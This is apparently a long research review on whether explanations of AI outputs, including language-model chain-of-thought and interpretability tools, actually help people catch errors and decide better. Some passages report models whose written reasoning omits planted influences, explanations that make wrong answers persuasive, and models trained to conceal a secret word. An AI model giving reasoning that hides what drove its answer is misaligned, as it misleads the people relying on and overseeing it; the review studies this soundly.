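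He and colleagues suspect that fluent replies made the explanations more plausible and strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth. The results fit this, but unlike the menu chatbots, the GPT-4 chatbot let people type anything they liked, and it both selected the explanations and described them. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fluent text from that of free conversation. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group after registering their plan for the study.

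### When a language model explains its own answer

When a language model makes the decision itself, it can also write the explanation. It can explain its answer afterwards or write out its reasoning first, which is called *chain-of-thought*. Developers introduced chain-of-thought to get better answers, and people now use it as an explanation too.

A language model generates each word from all the text before it, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. But the prompt can also affect the answer directly, and the reasoning need not mention every part of the prompt that made a difference.

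Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer by planting the influence themselves. Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions whose correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their written reasoning supported that choice without mentioning the pattern. Chen and colleagues (2025) planted hints in questions for newer models trained to reason at length, and the reasoning often left out a hint that had changed the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) cite Turpin and colleagues when they decline to treat written reasoning as a faithful record of a model's computation.

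*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test and gets a more favourable result. It measures whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps other language models predict its answers to related questions. On average the explanations helped, although for some model and dataset combinations they made no detectable difference or were unfaithful overall. Some explanations were "highly misleading", meaning every predicting model got the answer wrong after reading them.

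In one task, predicting people's incomes, education raised the risk of an unfaithful explanation by a factor of about 1.4 and occupation by about 1.25, while sex, race and age made no difference. Some of the unfaithfulness was unavoidable, because nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently each time, but the paper attributes most of it to other causes.

Tests with planted hints and prediction tests can both give correct results about the same model. Suppose a language model scores lender A's applicants and its reasoning always mentions loans and payment record. A reader could use that reasoning to predict most scores even if the model also took off points for certain first names. The explanation would do well in the prediction test but omit the fact that mattered most to an applicant with one of those names. The prediction test used language models as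 readers, and people might draw different conclusions from the same text.

An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. If a language model makes an arithmetic mistake and its reasoning includes it, the explanation is faithful, and it is useful because a reader can find the error. The greater danger is an explanation that makes a wrong answer look right, which the paper calls *adversarial helpfulness*. It cites two experiments from 2026, by Palta and colleagues and by Fan and colleagues, in which people often found explanations of wrong predictions persuasive.

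### Do readers catch the mistakes?

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who could not check the answers themselves. Written reasoning and explanations produced after the answer both made them more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only one type of explanation, which the paper calls a dual explanation, made them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

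Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. They first gave 27 students puzzles that asked them to work out the missing picture in a grid from the others. The students got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing either a written explanation or a heatmap. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, stayed level when they saw the AI's answer and rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when they saw the explanation.

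Two further experiments compared different kinds of support in groups of 20. One used the visual puzzles, and the other used logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone answered ten questions, and the AI was wrong on four. *Recovery* means rejecting the AI's wrong answer and choosing the right one.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Recovery, puzzles | Agreement when the AI was right, puzzles | Recovery, LSAT | Agreement when the AI was right, LSAT |
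|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's explanation | 16.2% | 84.2% | 47.5% | 89.2% |
| Probability of each option | 37.5% | 75.8% | 35.0% | 55.0% |

On the puzzles, people recovered from errors more than twice as often with probabilities as with explanations. Each group had 80 chances to recover (20 people with four wrong answers each), and people recovered 30 times with probabilities and 13 times with explanations. The difference in recovery across all the groups with AI support was not statistically significant (p = .055). The explained answers also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on these puzzles, so one group's wrong answers may have been easier to spot.

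On the LSAT questions, people did best with explanations. They got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the AI's answer and 55.5% for those who saw a human expert's explanation. The advantage in accuracy was significant, but the advantage in recovery is less certain because the paper prints the same test statistic for both, which may be a mistake. Even this best-performing group left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

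The contrast may arise partly because a reader can compare a written argument directly with a written question, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. The probabilities were also less useful on the LSAT questions, where the language model often gave a wrong answer a very high probability. Cohen and colleagues can't separate these causes, since the experiments used different models as well as different tasks. But the idea that checking matters fits the study of false trust, where people couldn't check the answers and explanations made them accept both right and wrong ones.

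### Six ways to lay out the reasoning

The layout of the reasoning may also affect how well people can check it. Lim and colleagues tested six formats on 50 people, using problems in arithmetic, logic and factual research. GPT-5 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only problems that it solved correctly in every format. They then planted a single error in some of the solutions and asked people to find the faulty step, if there was one.

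| Format | Preferred overall | Found the planted error | Reported an error in a correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plain chain-of-thought | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Majority answer from several chains | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| General template, then solution | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

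People liked the format with a plan best, but they found only 57.1% of the errors in it. Plain chain-of-thought did best on both measures of error-finding. A plan makes a solution's structure easier to see, but people still disagreed about which steps mattered most.

Lim and colleagues also stress that people thought a series of smaller problems was the best format for locating errors, yet raised the most false alarms with it by suspecting correct steps. People were right that the format helps to locate errors, since they found 90.5% of the planted ones with it.

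The differences in false alarms are less certain. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% represents at most six people, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. In the factual problems, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the scores for finding errors come from different mixes of problems. Because GPT-5 had originally solved every problem correctly, the study tests whether people can find a faulty step, not whether they would reject a wrong answer that came with convincing reasoning.

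## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Doctors and loan officers read explanations to help them make decisions, so the natural test of an explanation is whether it improves those decisions. Researchers seldom run that test, and many papers on explanation include no tests with people.

### How often do researchers test explanations on people?

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found a human study in 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%). They searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, for papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They then read the 253 that also contained a phrase suggesting an evaluation by people, and excluded 16 of those as off topic.

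The true share is probably higher. An abstract counted only if it had a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview", so "a user study with 300 participants" would not match. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. But they also cite a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that about one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated its method with users. The two samples differ too much to settle the matter, but the undercount may be more than tenfold. Some of the 18,254 papers also use explanations to make scientific discoveries, which may not need a user study.

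Many of the 128 human studies were weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part. Many simply asked people whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

### Substitutes for a real decision

Researchers who don't test decisions usually measure something easier. They ask people how well they understand the model, ask them to predict its output, or score the explanation's faithfulness automatically. An explanation can do well on any of these measures while decisions stay the same or get worse. Suppose a loan officer at lender B memorizes the table of scores. The officer could then predict every score but would be no better at noticing an applicant whose score is wrong.

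Three papers from 2020 and 2021 showed how much these measures can differ. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reported two online experiments and a think-aloud study about the fat content of meals. In one experiment, people used explanations to predict the AI's answer. In the other, they gave their own answer with the AI's help. The results of the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. In the decision task, people's trust and preferences didn't predict how well they performed.

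In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods, including LIME and anchors, on models for text and tables. People made more than 2,000 predictions of what a model would do, some before studying its explanations and some after. LIME clearly helped with tables, raising accuracy by about 11 percentage points, but most combinations of method and data made no clear difference. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help. The study didn't test real decisions, but two common substitutes for doing so, measuring how well people predict a model and asking them to rate its explanations, gave different results here.

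In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people, over several experiments, to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its coefficients or didn't. Those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they didn't follow it more closely when that would have helped them. People who saw the coefficients were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected that the extra information overloaded them. The coefficients were part of the model rather than a post-hoc explanation of it, but the result still counts against treating people's ability to predict a model as a measure of how well they use it.

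### What the meta-analyses find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments in a meta-analysis. The experiments measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which, like Cohen's *d*, is in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference to either result, and the researchers suggested that their colleagues put less effort into studying explanations.

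In a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and code studies of generative AI, and by October 2026 had 1,955 results from 420 papers. The two main findings (0.53 and −0.35) were similar to those of their earlier analysis. Unlike the earlier analysis, the newer one found that people gained more over working alone in studies where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002).

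That result doesn't show that the explanations caused the gain. It compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better AI or easier tasks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory for this reason. The analysis also measures the gain against people working without AI, so the gain includes whatever the AI's answer contributed.

Comparing AI support with and without explanations isolates the effect of the explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026) found that people perform better with explained AI support than with no support, but that adding explanations to AI support helps little. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains. In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, Haag (2025) also found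 that explanations were not the main reason for the improvement. The two analyses address the same question and probably share many studies, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

A small average effect can combine large benefits and large harms. Among 13 medical studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, explanations improved performance in 5, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. Finding out why these results differ is more useful than averaging them, and medicine has the most detailed trials for this purpose.

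### Heatmaps and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model. The study recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. About half saw only the AI's predictions, and the rest also saw heatmaps.

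Some of the models were deliberately biased. One overestimated the chance of pneumonia in patients aged 80 or more, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. This table shows how many percentage points the AI added or took away:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
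| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and even that may be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, which rules out a full recovery but not a modest benefit. As the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* points out, the irrelevant features were visible in the heatmaps. Most of the 4.4-point gain with the standard model came from the prediction, though it is sometimes quoted as a success for explanations.

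Other imaging studies have also found little benefit from adding a heatmap to a prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review that found a low risk of bias in only 8 of its studies, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with a SmoothGrad heatmap as well. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. In melanoma diagnosis, however, explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points over AI without explanations.

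Explanations that use examples have also had mixed results. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked clinicians to estimate the age of a foetus from ultrasound images. Seeing the model's prediction reduced their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding an explanation that compared the image with typical examples reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not significant. Some clinicians did worse with the explanation.

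### Pointing at the X-ray

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster et al., 2024) compared two types of explanation on chest X-rays. The researchers showed 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, eight cases each with advice from a simulated AI. Some physicians saw the relevant part of the X-ray marked, which the researchers call a local explanation. The others saw similar images from earlier cases, which the researchers call global explanations, although they are examples rather than a description of the whole model.

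When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with the marked region and 85.3% with the similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. So marking the region was clearly better when the AI was right and at most slightly worse when it was wrong. Neither type of explanation protected physicians from wrong advice, since about three-quarters of their diagnoses were wrong when they received it. The trial also can't show whether either explanation was better than none, because every physician saw one.

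### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

The best evidence for written explanations in medicine comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this trial, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases in their own words, using scans and a short description of the patient. One group had no AI. The others saw either a short answer from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

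Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without AI, 7.2 points higher than those with the short answer (p = 0.040) and 9.7 points higher than those with the list. Accuracy with the short answer or the list was not significantly higher than without AI.

Part of the advantage may come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave a short answer, and one extra correct diagnosis could raise a radiologist's accuracy by up to 5 percentage points. The advantage remained when the researchers controlled statistically for whether the advice was right, but it disappeared when they kept only the cases in which the diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in every format. As they point out, the excluded cases are the ones where the AI's help could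 differ most, so neither check settles how much of the advantage came from better advice.

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the gain to radiologists' being better able to judge the AI's answer. Their own figures support this only in part. These are the percentages of wrong diagnoses that radiologists adopted:

| Format | Explanation correct | Explanation also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 25.0% | 30.6% |
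| List of five diagnoses | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists resisted errors far better with step-by-step reasoning than with the list of five diseases, but no better than with the short answer. The reasoning did seem to help persuade them to accept correct diagnoses that came with a flawed explanation, which they did 94.0% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the short answer. The list may have done badly because it looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth disease.

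The radiologists rated all the formats as about equally helpful. A study that had only asked for their opinion would have found no difference.

### The same explanations for doctors and the public

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations on people with and without medical training. They asked 623 members of the public to look at 12 photographs each and decide whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some people also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images or an explanation by the language model GPT-4V. Here are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's own judgement:

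| Shown with the prediction | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The order is the same in every column. Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as we'd expect if explanations made people more willing to agree with the AI whatever its answer. The overall differences between the four versions were not statistically significant, but written explanations were significantly more harmful than confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Lay people also benefited from correct advice with a written explanation even when dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor.

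Whether such an explanation pays off therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with confidence alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. If *p* is the AI's accuracy and these effects stay the same, the explanation is worthwhile on average when

$$4.8\,p > 6.5\,(1-p), \quad\text{or}\quad p > 0.58$$

The AI in the study was right 83% of the time, so persuading people to follow its advice improved their accuracy. A trial with an accurate AI can therefore make an explanation look informative when it is only persuasive. The problem is most obvious when the AI makes no errors in the trial. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations helped, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree more would have raised their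 accuracy.

Xu and colleagues then gave 153 primary care doctors the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. The AI raised the share of correct first answers by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. Doctors improved most when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and least with written explanations, but the 8.1-point gap between these two versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268). This ranking is the basis for the report in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best without an explanation.

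The researchers also conclude that doctors resisted wrong advice, because it barely lowered their accuracy. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since doctors who get only 11.5% right on their own have little accuracy to lose. To allow for the task's difficulty, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students and found that more of them were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. But a student who doesn't know the disease will fall into that category whether or not they defer to the AI. It is plausible that doctors can catch errors that lay people miss, but this experiment doesn't establish it.

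### The brain-scan trial

People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in which 50 expert radiologists and 75 less experienced clinicians each examined 50 CT scans for bleeding. They worked without AI, with AI predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Clinicians lost more accuracy overall by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

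Annotations seem like a good remedy because they show a hesitant doctor where to look. Correct AI advice with annotations multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84, which would raise a doctor's accuracy from 80% to about 88%, for example. Doctors also found annotated predictions more useful than plain ones, but the annotations didn't save them a significant amount of time.

However, the 1.84 figure comes from comparing correct, annotated advice with no AI, so it combines the effect of the annotations with that of the prediction and leaves out cases where the AI was wrong. It is good evidence that an accurate AI with annotations helps doctors find bleeding, but not that the annotations caused the improvement.

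### Do explanations help when people can check them?

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2024), Fok and Weld propose that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. This fits Cohen and colleagues' experiments, where written explanations helped with logic questions, because people could check the explanation against the argument, but not with visual puzzles. It also fits Xu and colleagues' study, in which lay participants couldn't tell whether a mole's border was irregular in the medically relevant sense and so had little to check an explanation against.

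*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of how radiologists judge the spread of cancer, reports that radiologists could find local errors when an explanation pointed to lesions they could see for themselves. The same explanation didn't help them assess how the AI had combined the lesions into an overall stage. These findings come from interviews, not from measuring whether diagnoses improved.

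The chest X-ray trials are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Physicians in Prinster and colleagues' study could look at the marked region, yet they got most cases wrong when the advice was wrong. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial could see that a heatmap highlighted the wrong part of the body. One possible reply is that being able to check an explanation doesn't always make it possible to check the answer. A mark on the lung shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor must still decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia. If a logical argument proves valid when checked, however, its conclusion follows. This reply reconciles the hypothesis with Prinster and colleagues' result, but not with the result for the biased models in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, whose heatmaps gave clinicians a good reason to distrust the prediction. Those clinicians may not have recognised what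 the heatmaps showed, or may not have looked closely.

Explanations can also raise accuracy without any checking, as the mole experiment suggests. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive text and found that all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. People tend to judge such text poorly. Vaccaro and colleagues describe another experiment in which people working alone identified fake hotel reviews only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. So the hypothesis is more convincing about when explanations help people catch errors than about when they raise average accuracy. To test it, researchers would need to report results separately for right and wrong advice, which many don't.

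The hotel-review experiment also suggests that people's own skill at the task matters. With help from an AI that was right 73% of the time, people were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better to copy it. In a comparable experiment on identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

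People might acquire that skill if they were told whether each decision was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 result and found that participants received such feedback in only 10 of them. With explanations but no feedback, people and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

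This suggests that people can learn from experience which explanations to believe, even if they can't verify each one when they see it. The evidence is thin, since only 24 results combined explanations with feedback and no experiment varied only the feedback. Berger and colleagues also warn that late or unreliable feedback teaches people little. A radiologist may never learn a patient's outcome, and a lender can't observe whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

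## Do tools that look inside neural networks have the same limits?

Most of the explanations discussed so far describe how a model's output depends on its input. *Mechanistic interpretability* instead studies the computation inside a neural network. Researchers do this work after training too, and a large network contains far too many numbers for anyone to read. Like researchers who fit surrogates to inputs and outputs, they still have to show people something simpler in the network's place.

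A network processes its input in layers, each made up of many *units*. The number a unit outputs for a given input is its *activation*. These are the main tools for making activations readable:

| Tool | What stands in for the network | What people see |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | An image that strongly excites one unit | The image, sometimes beside real photographs |
| Sparse autoencoder | A few patterns that roughly add up to a layer's activations | A short label and some examples for each pattern |
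| Attribution graph | A more readable model that imitates parts of the network | A simplified diagram of boxes and arrows |
| Activation verbaliser | A text by another language model | The text |

### Images that excite a unit

Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise one unit's activation. If the result is full of feathers, the unit probably detects feathers. The plain method gives noisy pictures, so developers add constraints that make them look more natural. A viewer may not be able to tell which details come from the network and which from the constraints.

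Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested whether such images help people predict a unit's response. Ten participants saw some images that excite a unit strongly and some that barely excite it, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. They were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthetic images, compared with 50% for guessing. When the examples were real photographs, which the researchers had intended only as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time and were faster and more confident. A second experiment with 23 people gave similar results, and experts did no better than laypeople. The two new photographs were always chosen from those that excited the unit most and least, so people would probably do worse with ordinary ones.

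Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked what a visualisation can guarantee. At best, it gives the inputs for which a unit's activation *f* is highest and lowest, together with those two values. Someone who wants to predict the activation for a new input can always guess the midpoint, which is wrong by at most

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

They proved that no other way of using the visualisation has a better guarantee, even if the viewer knows that *f* comes from a neural network or that it is monotonic. Suppose we know only that lender A gives its highest score, 70, to punctual applicants with no loans, and its lowest, 10, to applicants with three loans and a missed payment. The safest guess for anyone else is 40, which could be off by up to 30.

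The theorem is compatible with the 82% because it covers the worst possible function and every input, while Borowski and colleagues' participants only had to choose between two photographs that produced extreme activations in a real network. But Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in Inception-V1, a real image classifier, when they compared the activations that synthetic images and photographs produce. Through the first two-thirds of its layers, a synthetic cat image produced activations no more like those of cat photographs than an aeroplane photograph did. The synthetic image activates the final "cat" unit, but largely by a different route through the network than a photograph does. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using these images to explore a network, not to confirm a theory about it.

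*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph test. It repeated the test with the strongly exciting examples replaced by photographs that carried almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for one network and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out whichever photograph looked like the weakly exciting examples. An earlier study had found the first network slightly easier to interpret (83% against 80%), but the second comes out ahead when each score is compared with its own baseline. Borowski and colleagues' main finding probably still holds, because real photographs also helped people more than synthetic images did (73% against 65%) when people saw one strongly exciting image and no weakly exciting examples.

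### Internal features and their labels

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers now study patterns of activation across units. They call these patterns *features*, though they are internal to the network, unlike input features such as income. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that finds them. It approximates the activations *x* at one layer as a sum of patterns $d_i$ from a large dictionary, each with a strength $a_i$, and training minimises

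$$\Bigl\|x - \sum_i a_i d_i\Bigr\|^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{penalty for using many patterns at once})$$

Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that nothing in this formula rewards patterns that people can understand. The meaning comes afterwards, when a person or a language model looks at the texts where a feature is most active and writes a label describing what they have in common. A language model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in other text, and the label's score measures how well these predictions match its actual activity.

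A label can score well and still be wrong, because the feature may respond to something that often occurs alongside what the label describes. The strongest examples can also mislead by being too narrow a sample. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in the language model BERT. A unit's sentences often seemed to share a clear theme, but the apparent theme changed when the researchers drew the sentences from a different collection of texts.

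In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report that they mislabeled a feature while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, adds numbers. Based on example texts, they thought the feature meant "the sum ends in 5", but it was active when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the wrong one fits 32 + 63. They could find the error because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, few enough to plot the feature's activation on all of them. Nobody can list every text that might activate a feature related to, say, refusing a request, and they expect labels for such features to be much less reliable.

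People can also feel sure of a wrong interpretation. Colin and colleagues' main study analysed 377 people's responses to features that sparse autoencoders had found in six image networks. Each person saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps showing where the feature was active, then either clicked where it would be active in a new photograph or described it in words. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a conventional network trained on labelled photographs and 71 for DINOv2, a newer general-purpose network. Yet people were most confident when describing DINOv2's features. Six networks are too few to establish a general relationship between confidence and accuracy. A heatmap, itself a post-hoc explanation, also defined the "right" place to click, although a second heatmap method gave broadly the same ranking.

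### A readable copy of the network

Labels alone don't show how features combine to produce an answer. Ameisen and colleagues' method for tracing this has five steps:

1. Train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a set of features that imitates the main blocks of units in every layer. As with a sparse autoencoder, training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many features active at once.
2. Put these features in place of the original blocks. This gives a *replacement model*. It keeps the network's original *attention*, the part that moves information between words.
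3. For the prompt under study, add back whatever the features got wrong and hold the attention fixed.
4. Draw an *attribution graph*, in which arrows show how much each active feature contributes to other features and to the output.
5. Remove the less influential features and arrows.

The replacement model from the second step is a rough copy of the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active for each word or word fragment.

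After the third step, the copy's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the researchers have added the errors back. We could do the same for lender B by drawing a line through the applicant's score of 50. A line with any slope would be right about that applicant, so the match wouldn't tell us what another loan would do to the score. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar comparison and acknowledge that a copy with no error might still work differently from the original. In one case, the original may contain a chain of "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features that reinforce each other over several layers, but the transcoder merges the repeated steps, so the chain disappears from the graph.

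Matching the output on half of the test prompts is also different from explaining half of them. The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Some failures come from what the method leaves out. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B beside the correct option, but not to anything that showed how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step depended on attention, which the method holds fixed. Another prompt used scrambled spelling to request malicious software. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words stood for errors, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

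Presentation matters here too, because a full graph can have millions of arrows and researchers have to simplify it. The default pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, compared with 0.70 for the default version with 55 nodes. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a diagram with a few labelled boxes. They deliberately leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that recognise a maths problem, and they don't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram accounts for. Most readers see this diagram, which is much tidier than the graph behind it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for drawing such graphs, describes them as revealing a model's steps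 only "partially".

### Descriptions in plain language

Researchers have also trained language models to put activations into words. Pan and colleagues (2024) did this for questions about the instructions a model had received. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) built more general versions, which take another model's activations as part of their prompt and answer questions about them. They tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The best existing tool for looking inside the models found the word 4% of the time, and the oracle found it 21% of the time.

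That is a large improvement, but most of the answers were still wrong, and someone using an oracle on a real question has no correct answer to check against. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tried five ways to estimate how far to trust an answer. Asking the oracle for a numerical confidence rating gave no useful signal. For free-text answers, the best guide was how well twenty sampled answers agreed with each other.

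A *natural language autoencoder* doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model together. The *verbaliser* turns an activation vector *h* (the list of activations at one layer for one word) into a few short passages of English, and the *reconstructor* turns the passages back into a vector *ĥ*. Training rewards the verbaliser when *ĥ* is close to *h*. They report success as the fraction of variance explained:

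$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar{h}\|^2}$$

where *h̄* is the average vector. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. For three Claude models, the scores reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The descriptions can be useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the answer began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

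But the descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific details, and that statements that recurred across neighbouring words were more often true. They could check these statements against the text, but they had no such check for statements about what the model was doing with it.

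More training doesn't solve the problem. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that other models' descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour during training but also gained more unsupported details. Chen then rewarded a description for how well it captures the whole range of activations that fit it, rather than for recovering one vector. This kept the gains in usefulness, and unsupported details increased more slowly.

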